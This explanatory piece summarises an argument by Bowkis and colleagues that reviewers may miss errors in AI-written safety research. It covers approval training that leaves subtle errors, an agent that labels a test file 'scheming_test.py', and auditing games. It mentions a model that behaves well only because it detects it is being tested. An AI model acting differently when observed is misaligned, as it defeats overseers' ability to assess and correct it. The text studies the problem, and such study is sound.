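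Bowkis and colleagues argue that when reviewers can't rely on a score, errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that developers train models on human approval, which removes only the errors people notice.

Suppose a model's work contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. Overall, they catch 60%. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious errors and 70 subtle ones remain, and reviewers will catch only 37.5% of those. The work has still improved, since 50 errors now escape instead of 80, but a reviewer who relies on her old catch rate will trust the work too much.

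AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. A reviewer can understand that mistake once someone points it out, but might never think to check the file name. Eventually, an AI system might offer a safety argument that no person can follow, and then reviewers couldn't find an error in it.

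People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of experiments even if each one is sound. Suppose a model behaves well in ten experiments but could detect in each one that it was being tested. All ten reports may be accurate, yet together they provide little more evidence than one. AI could produce hundreds of such reports, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers would struggle to see which ones share an assumption.

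In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that experts miss at first. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't count on this for AI safety, because a wrong assessment could lead them to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often experts catch errors. They also accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

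Researchers can measure part of the problem with *auditing games*, in which organisers give a model a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can test whether AI-written safety research finds the kinds of flaw that people know how to create, but not whether it would find a kind that nobody has thought of.
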